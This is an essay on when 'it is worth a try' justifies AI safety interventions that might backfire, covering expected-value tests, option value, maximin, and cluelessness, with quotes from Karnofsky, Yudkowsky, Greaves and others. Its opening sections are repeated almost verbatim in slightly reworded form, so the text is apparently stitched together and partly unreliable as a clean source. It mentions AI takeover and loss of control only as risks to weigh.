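# When "it is worth a try" is a sound argument for AI safety interventions that could do harm

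## What it takes for "it is worth a try" to be a good reason

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. People in the field try to make AI development go better through interventions such as doing technical research, drafting laws, publishing warnings, and sometimes starting AI companies. Nobody can prove in advance that an intervention will work, so its defenders often argue that it is worth a try because it might help and, if it fails, nobody is worse off.

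The unstated premise of "it is worth a try" is that the plan has a *capped downside*, meaning that the worst realistic outcome is losing the money, time and reputation that people put in. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of writing a novel that no publisher wants, which wastes some of the writer's time. The guide also describes a newcomer who takes a half-finished idea for improving the world to every millionaire who might fund it. The donors say no and are then less willing to meet anyone with a similar idea, so the newcomer has also set back other people's work, including the work of people with better plans.

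How often the cap holds depends on the field. 80,000 Hours regards global health as fairly safe because the field is huge and respected, and its results are often measurable. It thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate. Plans in such a field tend to have a *two-sided outcome*, meaning the result may be much better or much worse than the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the intervention.

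Baselines are easy to get wrong. Take a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian, while a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and walks on. The student seems to be helping, but without the student the patient would have had a doctor. In AI the baseline is often the whole dispute. In an interview published in October 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin discussed with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at the AI company Anthropic, what would happen if safety-minded people left the race. Karnofsky thought that if everyone who finds AI very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, the remaining players would take the investment and much of the talent, and the world would be worse off. Someone who expects those players to slow down as well will reach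 the opposite verdict on the same job. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and told Wiblin he was "not exactly a neutral party".)

### A test with the harm left in

Let *p* be the chance that an intervention helps and *B* the average benefit when it does. Let *q* be the chance that it does harm and *L* the average size of that harm, with both *B* and *L* counted from the baseline. Let *c* be the cost, including whatever good the same money and people would have done elsewhere. On average the intervention is worth doing if

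p·B > q·L + c

The remaining probability, 1 − p − q, is the chance that nothing much happens. If the downside is capped, q is zero and the test simplifies to p·B > c. When the benefit is something like preventing a global catastrophe, B is so large that almost any p will pass, which is a big part of why "worth a try" sounds so convincing in AI safety.

But high stakes usually raise L as well as B. As 80,000 Hours puts it, the more important the problem, the worse it is to set it back. Suppose the harm is k times as large as the benefit, so that L = k·B. The expected gain before costs is then B × (p − k·q). A more important problem means a larger B, which makes the plan worse if p − k·q is negative. High stakes therefore can't justify a plan when the doubt is about whether p − k·q is positive.

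Small changes in these quantities can change the answer. As an invented example, suppose B and L are both 100, p is 10% and c is 1.

| Chance of harm (q) | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 1 | +9 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 15% | 10 | 15 | 1 | −6 |

The break-even point is a 9% chance of harm. Telling a 5% chance from a 15% chance is hard even with repeated trials, because twenty attempts would produce on average one bad outcome at the lower rate and three at the higher. Most AI interventions are attempted only once. This difficulty is the usual source of *sign uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether an action helps or harms on balance.

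An average can also hide the *downside tail*, the unlikely but very bad results of an action. Suppose q is still 5%, where the plan looked good, but one in ten of the bad outcomes is ten times as bad as the others. The average harm rises from 100 to 190, the expected harm rises from 5 to 9.5, and the plan is worth −0.5. An event with a probability of half a percent, the sort that planners forget to list, has turned a good bet into a slightly bad one.

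The size of L also depends on *reversibility*, which is how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo an action's effects, and who can do it. In its early days 80,000 Hours got easy publicity by promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the salary. It later issued several statements that most people should not do this, but many people still believe it is the organisation's top recommendation. An irreversible step also loses option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

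### Numbers for an AI project

Outside AI, researchers have measured how often some well-meant social programmes do harm. The standard example is Scared Straight, a crime prevention programme that raised crime. AI interventions have no comparable record, only placeholder numbers. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model for comparing charitable projects. The model draws random values for its inputs many thousands of times and adds up the results. A comment under *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a forum post on the need for more attention to downside risk, lists the model's default settings for a very large project to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what its developers intend.

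By those defaults, the project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, the effect is good 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time, which gives a 1.89% chance of helping and a 0.81% chance of harming. Leaving cost aside, the project does more harm than good in expectation once the average harm exceeds about 2.3 times the average benefit (1.89 divided by 0.81). The 97.3% doesn't affect this ratio, so it matters for whether the project is worth its price but not for whether the project is good or bad for the world.

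These figures are illustrative inputs, not measurements. In the discussion under the model's announcement, a member of the Rethink Priorities team told readers to put "very little trust" in the defaults, because the team had struggled to agree on better ones. The defaults also appear to set the average harm at only 30% of the average benefit, far below the break-even ratio, so the project passes easily. The 30% is itself an assumption, and the 70% is uncertain too, because the team found it plausible that spending several billion dollars would be more likely to have some effect, but that the effect would be less likely to be good.

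The break-even ratio of harm to benefit falls quickly as the chance of a good effect drops. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the same research, describes a scenario in which an effect is good 55% of the time, so the harm needs to be only 1.2 times the benefit for the project to turn negative. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Karnofsky as thinking the odds that such work does good are "worse than 51/49". At 51 to 49, the project turns negative if the harm is 4% larger than the benefit, and nobody can estimate either to within 4%.

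Clatterbuck concludes that a project can be worthwhile despite a decent chance of backfiring if it reduces risk by a very large amount per dollar, but that for more realistic projects, the chance and consequences of backfire matter enormously. I would give more weight to the second claim, because in the talk's scenario the harm is smaller than the benefit.

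## What it takes for "it is worth a try" to be a good reason

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. People in the field do technical research, draft laws, publish warnings and sometimes start AI companies. These are all *interventions*, or deliberate attempts to make AI development go better. Because nobody can prove in advance that an intervention will work, its defenders often argue more modestly that it might help and that nobody is worse off if it fails, so it is worth a try.

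The hidden premise is that failure would only waste effort. Such a plan has a *capped downside*, meaning that people can realistically lose no more than the money, time and reputation they put in. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from a careers non-profit, gives the example of an author who wastes some time on a novel that no publisher wants. The guide also describes a newcomer who takes a half-finished idea for improving the world to every millionaire who might fund it. The donors say no and become less willing to meet anyone with a similar idea, which sets back other people's work as well as the newcomer's, including the work of people with better plans.

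How often the cap holds depends on the field. 80,000 Hours regards global health as fairly safe because it is huge, respected and often measurable. It thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate. Plans in such a field tend to have a *two-sided outcome*, meaning the result may be much better or much worse than the *baseline* (what would have happened without the intervention).

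Baselines are easy to get wrong. Take a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian, while a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and walks on. The student seems to be helping, but without the student the patient would have had a doctor. In AI the baseline is often the whole dispute. In an interview published in October 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin discussed with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at the AI company Anthropic, what would happen if safety-minded people left the race. Karnofsky thought that if they all stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, the remaining players would take the investment and much of the talent, and the world would be worse off. Someone who expects those players to slow down as well will reach the opposite verdict on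 the same job. (Karnofsky's wife is Anthropic's president, and he told Wiblin that he was "not exactly a neutral party".)

### A test with the harm left in

Let *p* be the chance that an intervention helps and *B* the average benefit when it does. Let *q* be the chance that it does harm and *L* the average size of that harm, with both *B* and *L* counted from the baseline. Let *c* be the cost, including whatever good the same money and people would have done elsewhere. On average the intervention is worth doing if

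p·B > q·L + c

The remaining probability, 1 − p − q, is the chance that nothing much happens. If the downside is capped, q is zero and the test becomes p·B > c. When the benefit is something like preventing a global catastrophe, B is so large that almost any p satisfies the test, which is a big part of why "worth a try" sounds so convincing in AI safety.

But high stakes usually raise L as well as B. 80,000 Hours points out that setbacks do more damage when the problem is more important. If the harm is k times as large as the benefit, so that L = k·B, the expected gain before costs is B × (p − k·q). A more important problem has a larger B, which makes the plan better if p − k·q is positive and worse if it is negative. High stakes therefore can't justify a plan if the doubt is whether p − k·q is positive.

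Small differences in these quantities can change the answer. Suppose B and L are both 100, p is 10% and c is 1.

| Chance of harm (q) | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 1 | +9 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 15% | 10 | 15 | 1 | −6 |

The break-even point is a 9% chance of harm. A 5% chance is hard to tell from a 15% chance even with repeated trials, because twenty attempts would produce an average of one bad outcome at the lower rate and three at the higher. Most AI interventions get only one attempt, so the usual result is *sign uncertainty*, or not knowing whether an action helps or harms on balance.

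An average can also hide the *downside tail*, the unlikely but very bad results of an action. If q stays at 5%, where the plan looked good, but one in ten of the bad outcomes is ten times as bad as the others, the average harm rises from 100 to 190 and the expected harm from 5 to 9.5. The plan is now worth −0.5 because of an event with a probability of half a percent, the sort of event that a planner forgets to list.

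*Reversibility*, meaning how fully, quickly and easily an action's effects can be undone and by whom, also affects the size of L. In its early days 80,000 Hours got easy publicity by promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It later issued several statements that most people should not do this, but these did not fully undo the public impression, and many people still believe it is the organisation's top recommendation. An irreversible step also removes option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

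### Numbers for an AI project

Outside AI, researchers have measured how often some well-meant social programmes do harm. The standard example is Scared Straight, a crime prevention programme that raised crime. AI interventions have no comparable record, only placeholder figures. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model that compares charitable projects by running many thousands of simulations with randomly drawn inputs. A comment under *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a forum post in favour of more attention to downside risk, lists the model's default settings for a very large project to reduce the risk from misaligned AI (AI that does not do what its developers intend).

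By those defaults, the project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, the effect is good 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time, so the project has a 1.89% chance of helping and a 0.81% chance of doing harm. Leaving cost aside, its expected value is negative if the average harm is more than about 2.3 times the average benefit (1.89 divided by 0.81). The 97.3% chance of no effect doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect whether the project is worth its cost.

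These figures are illustrative, not measured. In the discussion under the model's announcement, a member of the Rethink Priorities team told readers to put "very little trust" in the defaults, because the team had struggled to agree on better ones. The defaults also appear to assume that the average harm is only 30% of the average benefit, far below the break-even ratio, so the project passes easily before costs. The 70% is uncertain too. The team found it plausible that spending several billion dollars would be more likely to have some effect and less likely to have a good one.

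The break-even ratio falls quickly as that share drops. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the same research, considers a scenario where an effect is good 55% of the time. The project then turns negative if the harm is only 1.2 times the benefit. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Karnofsky as putting the odds at "worse than 51/49". At 51 to 49, the project turns negative if the harm is just over 4% larger than the benefit, and nobody can estimate either that precisely.

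Even with every input fixed, the model's answer is unstable. When Rethink Priorities ran it 150,000 times with a long future in view, the expected value of such projects switched between positive and negative from one batch to the next. It settled only after billions of runs, because nearly all the value comes from very rare outcomes. The model also draws each input independently, a problem that more computing does not fix. If projects tend to backfire in the same futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, the true expected value could be massively negative.

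### How safety work does harm

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) roughly ranks the ways that alignment work, the technical effort to make AI act as its developer intends, could backfire. It lists speeding up AI progress as the most likely. A system that does what its developer wants is safer, but it is also a better product, which attracts money and interest and helps researchers build the next system. An increase in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety work is called a *capability externality*. It does net harm if the work advances capabilities more than safeguards. It is worse where *race dynamics* are strong, meaning that competing developers feel pressure to cut precautions to avoid falling behind.

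An intervention can also do harm through false reassurance, because people who believe that someone has solved the problem stop taking other precautions. Guest and colleagues describe a related problem, the "dangerous valley", which can arise without false beliefs. Suppose a company gains 10 by releasing a system, and an accident would cost the world 1,000, of which the company would bear 50. At a 30% chance of an accident, the company expects to lose 15 from accidents, more than it would gain, so it doesn't release the system. Safety work then cuts the chance to 10%. The company's expected loss falls to 5, so it releases the system, and the world faces an expected loss of 100 where it had faced none. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* argues more generally that if AI is bound to fail at some point, and safety measures let it grow more powerful first, then they make the eventual failure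 worse. The weak point is the assumption that AI is bound to fail, because the conclusion doesn't follow if safety work can prevent the failure altogether.

AI safety interventions can also concentrate power. An AI that reliably obeys its developer will also obey a developer who wants to seize control of a country. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes the dilemma in an interview excerpted in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*. A handful of AI companies can coordinate more easily than ten can and are easier for governments to regulate, but if they succeed, a very small group holds a very powerful technology. Well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Keeping the number of developers small may be worth the dangers for those at the high end, but for those at the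 low end it creates more risk than it removes.

*Backlash* is opposition that would have been weaker or absent without the intervention. Karnofsky thinks AI is more prone to it than global health, because for almost any aim in AI some coalition wants the exact opposite. An intervention can also crowd out other work, which is harder to notice. After 80,000 Hours announced that it would research how to do good with a career, others in its community put off starting anything similar. In alignment, a promising method could similarly draw everyone away from a different one that would have worked.

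The last route is conflict between states, which Schmied lists among the dangers of AI governance. If a government tries to stop a rival's AI project for the sake of safety, the rival may think it is trying to win. Clatterbuck makes a similar point about any measure that depends on how people react to it, noting that even a law meant to prevent nuclear war could make one more likely.

None of these writers concludes that people should stop. Guest and colleagues expect alignment work to be highly beneficial if its supporters guard against the problems. Schmied is about 60% confident that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, and holds that view loosely. They disagree about which interventions are risky. Clatterbuck speculatively ranks governance and evaluations among the safer things to do about AI, whereas Schmied calls governance interventions "obviously high-variance". Schmied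 has the better case on laws, since a law binds everyone and moves power towards somebody. But a list of routes to harm shows only that q is above zero, not how large it is, so a critic who offers nothing more has left out a term of the test, as the enthusiast did.

### Five questions to ask of a real case

Real plans arrive without values for p, q, B, L and c. Five questions get at them:

1. What did the plan's authors expect?
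2. How bad could it get?
3. Could it be undone, and by whom?
4. What would have happened otherwise?
5. What could have been known beforehand?

What the people who proposed the intervention expected shows which benefit they were counting on, and whether they had considered harm or had implicitly set q to zero. Asking how bad it could get directs attention to the tail of rare, severe outcomes, which a typical bad outcome does not reveal. The "by whom" matters because the person who starts something often cannot stop it. A founder can lose control of a company, and a researcher cannot unpublish a method. What would have happened otherwise is usually the hardest question to answer, because nobody can observe it.

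We ask about prior knowledge so that we don't judge a decision by its result. In the worked example, a plan with a 5% chance of disaster is a good bet even if disaster follows. A plan with a 15% chance is a bad bet, but about six times in seven no disaster will happen, and the people who chose it may well try something similar again.

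## Decision rules for actions that may do harm

The break-even test requires the chance and size of both the benefit and the harm, and people who plan AI interventions seldom have any of these numbers. They tend to argue from simpler rules, such as gambling when they are losing, waiting when an action can't be undone, or avoiding the worst case. Each rule is good advice only in some situations, which simple arithmetic can identify. The hardest situation is when nobody can tell whether a plan would do more good than harm, and philosophers disagree about whether any rule covers it.

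### Gamble when losing

Some people who expect AI to end in catastrophe reason about wild plans the way a football team does when it is a goal down in the last minute and sends its goalkeeper up for a corner kick. The team becomes more likely to concede again, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

To see when they are right, suppose that humanity survives the arrival of very powerful AI if its *safety margin* is above zero. The margin is the amount by which humanity's precautions exceed what the danger requires. Nobody knows it beforehand, so let it follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and spread s. Then

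chance of survival = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gamble is a plan that increases s. The table shows the effect of doubling s from 1 to 2, and the effect if the gamble also lowers m by 1, since plans that shake things up tend to break things too.

| Mean margin at the start | Survival without the gamble | Spread doubled | Spread doubled, mean lowered by 1 |
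|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 7% | 2% |
| −1 | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| +1 | 84% | 69% | 50% |

At a mean of −1, doubling the spread nearly doubles the chance of survival, but at a mean of +1 it lowers that chance by 15 percentage points. If the gamble also lowers the mean from −1 to −2, the gain disappears. A gamble helps only if it raises the ratio of the mean to the spread, m/s. Doubling the spread from a mean of −1 therefore helps only if the mean falls by less than 1, and from a mean of −0.1 only if it falls by less than 0.1. All this assumes that only survival counts. A wider spread also makes the worst failures more likely, which matters if some failures are worse than others.

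Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that m is far below zero, yet he is a fierce critic of desperate gambles. In "Death with Dignity", posted on 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity was almost certain to die and should try to do so with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns a point even if the chance stays close to zero. Anyone who accepts that measure should welcome a gamble that really raises the odds. But Yudkowsky told readers not to back a clever scheme on the grounds that everyone will die anyway if it can't work.

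Yudkowsky's main reason was that people who make one convenient assumption go on to make more. If a plan needs three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 1,000. He thought an argument of this kind could justify one such assumption at most, ever, and that the people who use it don't keep count. He also thought that desperate schemes usually do active harm, because the people who invent them answer every objection with "we're doomed otherwise". In the terms of the model, they count the increase in s and ignore the effect on m. The schemes also use up people and money that could have gone to preparing for unexpected luck.

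In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's bleak premises for the sake of argument but finds his slogan demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. Playing to your outs is sound in cards because the player knows what is in the deck and can count the outs. With AI, nobody knows what the outs are or how likely each is, and it is easy to slide from hoping for one to assuming that it will come.

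We can also use the model to work out how sure a gambler needs to be that the outlook is bad. If the gambler thinks m is either −3 or +1, the gamble that doubles the spread and lowers the mean by 1 adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of survival in the first case and takes away 34 in the second. To break even, the gambler needs to be about 94% sure that m is −3. "If we're doomed, it can't hurt" is true, but it leaves out the worlds where we aren't doomed and the gamble can do harm. Even a 1 in 2 chance of catastrophe, the top of the range of informed opinion, puts m at exactly zero, where a wider spread gains nothing. If the chance of catastrophe is lower, a wider spread makes survival less likely. The rule is therefore useful only to people who think catastrophe is more likely than not.

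### Wait when the act is irreversible

If a plan can't be undone and better information is coming, it may be better to wait. Economists worked out the value of waiting for decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A landowner can develop a piece of land now or leave the choice until later. Development is permanent. By the later date the owner will know what the developed land and the preserved land are each worth. A conventional analyst replaces these uncertain future values with their averages and picks the better average, which Fisher admits to having done himself. But an owner who waits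 will see the actual values and can pick the better one in every case. The average of the best choices is never lower than the best of the averages, and the gap between them is the option value:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over all the ways the future might go. The formula doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, so an owner who cares only about the average result should still count the option value.

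Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, compared with doing nothing. Acting now is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the planners can first learn which case they are in, they will act only in the good one, which raises the average to 6, so the option value of waiting is 4. But the opportunity may close while they wait. Waiting is then worth 6 times the chance that the opportunity stays open, so acting now is better only if the chance of its closing is more than two thirds.

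Most real plans are only partly irreversible, and most information is only partly reliable. The same plan looks very different under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of learning first | Waiting loses if the chance of closing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, information is perfect | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| Harm can be undone at a cost of 2 | 5.2 | 6 | 13% |
| Harm can be undone at that cost half the time | 3.6 | 6 | 40% |
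| Harm is permanent, information is right 80% of the time | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Harm is permanent, information is right 60% of the time | 2 | 2 | 0% |

If the planners can undo the harm at a loss of 2, a bad outcome means losing 2 instead of 10, so they may as well go ahead unless the opportunity is very likely to last. Building in a way to stop is therefore very valuable, provided that it works. In the last row, the information is right only 60% of the time, so bad news lowers the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 50%, which is never a reason to drop the plan. The planners would do the same thing whatever they heard, so they gain nothing by waiting. People who call for more research before a decision should be able to name a result that would change it.

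The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption often fails for AI interventions. For example, a safety law has to be passed before anyone can learn how companies respond to it.

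Trying the plan on a small scale can then be better than waiting or going ahead in full. In the example, a trial at a tenth of the full size would do 1 unit of harm in the bad case instead of 10. If the trial showed which case was true and the planners could then scale up, the plan would be worth 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, almost as much as with free and perfect information. But some harms don't shrink with the size of the trial. For example, a researcher who shows a dangerous method to only a few people can't assume that this will limit the harm to a tenth.

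Acting can sometimes keep more options open than doing nothing. If a government limits pollution in a lake and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can lift the limit, but if it sets no limit and the lake dies, it can't undo the damage. Anyone who thinks that releasing a powerful AI system is hard to reverse can make the same argument for holding the release back, as long as the restriction could be lifted later.

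Holden Karnofsky has an objection to option value that applies most strongly in politics. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Wiblin raised the conflict between people who want to concentrate control over AI to keep it safe and people who want to spread it out to prevent tyranny. He suggested that one could perhaps develop policies in both directions and choose later, when it is clearer which threat is bigger. Karnofsky replied that option value in policy is "kind of a bad concept". A charity or a company that keeps its options open will usually make the later choice itself, but someone who gives a government a new power doesn't know who will be in office when it is used, or what they will want.

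In the worked example, suppose a successor with opposite aims makes the later choice and goes ahead only if the plan does harm. The option is then worth −4 instead of +6. With a 40% chance of such a successor, its average value is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. Above 60%, having the option is worse than not having it. An incompetent successor who ignores the information would do less damage than a hostile one. Reversibility has the same problem, because if a law can easily be repealed when it does harm, its opponents can also repeal it when it works.

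Karnofsky's objection doesn't apply when the person who waits will also make the later decision. A researcher who holds back a paper for six months can still publish it, and nobody else gains any power in the meantime. For most laws and institutions, though, anyone who argues that "we can always change it later" needs to say clearly who "we" will be.

### Avoid the worst case

People who follow the precautionary principle hold back from an action that might do serious harm, even without proof that it would. *Maximin*, a strict version of the principle, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It doesn't use probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them.

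If we measure outcomes relative to doing nothing, maximin rejects every intervention that could do harm, because doing nothing always scores zero and the intervention's worst outcome scores below zero. But doing nothing scores zero only because we use it as the baseline. It could lead to a range of futures, some of which may be catastrophic.

Suppose that without a plan there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. The plan cuts that chance to 5% but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a different catastrophe with a loss of 1,100. The expected loss falls from 100 to about 50. Someone who follows maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, would still reject the plan because 1,100 is worse than 1,000. Without the added catastrophe, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 either way, so maximin gives no reason to prefer a 5% chance of it to a 10% chance.

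One repair is to count a missed benefit as a loss and choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This at least treats inaction as a choice with consequences. But in the example of a plan worth either +10 or −10, acting and not acting could each lead to a regret of 10, so the rule can't decide between them without the probabilities.

Careful people can also reach opposite conclusions by applying precaution to different actions. Those who see building advanced AI as the risky action will support laws or other interventions to restrain it, while those who see the new law as the risky action will want to leave things alone.

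Maximin is even harder to apply in AI safety because measures against a takeover by AI systems can make a takeover by humans more likely, and either could be the worst case. Karnofsky suggested to 80,000 Hours that a human who took over might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering on purpose. Anyone applying the rule must therefore first decide which takeover would be worse, and well-informed people can disagree about that.

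Improving security could also have a downside. Wiblin described a proposal from people at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They hope that the United States and China won't race to build the most powerful AI if each fears that the other could sabotage its systems. On that view, protection against sabotage might remove a reason for restraint. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen, but he thought it was also very possible that governments that suspect sabotage would go ahead anyway, because they expect their rivals to take the same chance. He thought better protection could well be good, but he wouldn't promise that it had no bad side effects. He said he would argue with almost anyone who was sure that their work in AI could only help.

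Precaution works better where leaving things alone is known to be fairly safe. Wiblin and Karnofsky both want most new technologies to go ahead, with people fixing problems as they appear. Wiblin makes exceptions for machines at least as capable as humans and for creating new diseases to study them, and Karnofsky agrees. Not creating a new disease leaves the world as it is, while creating one could, at worst, cause a pandemic that would not otherwise have happened. Few AI safety interventions have such a safe alternative. Their proponents are usually trying to change a course they already consider dangerous, so the case for holding back needs an estimate of the worst outcomes both with and without the intervention.

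### When nobody knows the sign

Suppose someone has tried to estimate both tails and still can't tell whether the plan helps or harms. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, separates two situations that feel alike. The first arises with every action. Helping an old lady across the road delays both people by a few seconds, which also delays everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay means a different child, who will do different things for a lifetime. These effects don't cancel out, because the total effect of many independent steps in random directions tends to grow, roughly with the square root of their number. In hindsight, the remote effects of helping the old lady almost certainly outweigh the help she got, and they are as likely to be bad as good.

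Greaves argues that this *simple* cluelessness is not a problem for decision-making. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they cancel out when we compare expected values, leaving only the benefit to the old lady.

*Complex* cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to expect large, systematic effects in opposite directions and no clear way to weigh them up. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't cancel them as we did the stories about the dictator. The ways AI safety work may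 backfire fit this description well. For example, the claim that a safety technique will make AI more profitable is a specific prediction about how companies behave, and there is no matching prediction in the opposite direction to cancel it.

On one view, which Greaves thinks may be correct, a rational person settles on a probability, however uncomfortable, calculates the expected value and acts on it. The alternative is to let the evidence support a range of probabilities. Suppose an AI project's possible harm is as large as its possible benefit, and the evidence allows any chance between 45% and 60% that its effect, if it has one, is good. The expected effect then lies between −10% and +20% of the benefit.

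Greaves considers three ways to choose in such a case. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the range, so both doing the project and leaving it are permissible. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any of the probabilities, so neither is permissible. On the third rule, it is indeterminate which of the two options is permissible. She finds the third closest to how cluelessness feels, but she is not sure that the feeling deserves much respect. Most people manage to choose a degree course or decide whether to have children, though those decisions involve the same kind of conflicting reasons.

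*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes. Simon Friederich thinks a distinction drawn by the philosopher David Lewis can help show which cases are genuinely complex. Lewis separated effects that depend delicately on background circumstances from those that would have followed under many different circumstances.

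DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, takes a much stricter position, arguing that impartial altruism gives us no justified preference between any two actions. Impartial altruism means counting everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. To prefer one action to another on those grounds, we need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. But we can picture the far future only in very coarse terms, such as "misaligned AIs take over", and there are outcomes we haven't thought of at all. If our picture is too coarse to tell which action the ideal reasoner would prefer, any precise estimate we write down is arbitrary. DiGiovanni believes it is too coarse for every pair of actions.

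On this view, we also can't assume that the considerations we have missed will cancel out, because discovering one of them should change what we expect of the rest. AI safety has produced some discoveries of this kind. *Quotes* reproduces one, an argument by the writer Wei Dai that some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and governments, who won't allow a system's release until someone has solved them, while others are hard to see. Solving an obvious problem may therefore do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. A researcher who had never heard this argument would have counted all progress on the obvious problems as a gain. DiGiovanni asks how many more such arguments are still undiscovered, and whether they count for or against intervening.

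The most natural response is that if no option is better than any other, one may as well carry on as planned. DiGiovanni answers that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide a person who is clueless about the total consequences. Someone who rejects the argument should be clear about where it goes wrong, because that affects what to do next. If they think we may set aside the effects we are clueless about, they should probably work on nearer problems. Someone who thinks we can always form a best guess about the whole future has to include every strange consideration in that guess, not just the first few that favour the plan.

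A more technical objection is that someone who can't compare A with B might swap A for B, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. DiGiovanni replies that this objection relies on a principle about sequences of choices that is less plausible than the premise it is meant to refute.

One objection is that the argument would also count against everyday decisions, since we make those without knowing all their consequences. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgement when we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. That is roughly true of people choosing a school or a job, but not of people trying to improve the next billion years.

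Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion with less philosophy. His odds of "worse than 51/49" apply to work meant to improve the whole long-run future, and he told 80,000 Hours that bednets would also be close to 50/50 if judged by their effect on all future generations. Wiblin thought the odds for the best alignment and security work were more like 60/40 over the next 20 to 50 years, if the work mattered at all. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that the odds improve as the scope narrows, but added that most people who go into AI do so because of the larger potential benefit. He does the work anyway and accepts that his own impact may be negative.

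Karnofsky is also more hopeful about the field as a whole than about any one person in it, because independent errors tend to average out. If 10,000 projects of equal size each had a 51% chance of doing good, and their results were independent, there would be about a 98% chance that the good ones outnumbered the bad. With 1,000 projects, the chance would be about 73%. Both figures depend on the results being independent. If most of the projects share one mistake, for example if they all speed up AI and that turns out to be the effect that matters, adding more of them makes the result worse.

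Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that people in the field worry too much about doing harm by accident. He was once asked to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly been bad for the world, and to explain how. He said he might have crowded out better researchers, persuaded people of something false, or made irresponsible projects look respectable. But he thought that when someone makes a serious effort to do good, the work is more likely not to matter than to do harm. He usually finds fears of large accidental harm quantitatively implausible, because changing the world a great deal takes a great deal of effort, and few people do it by accident.

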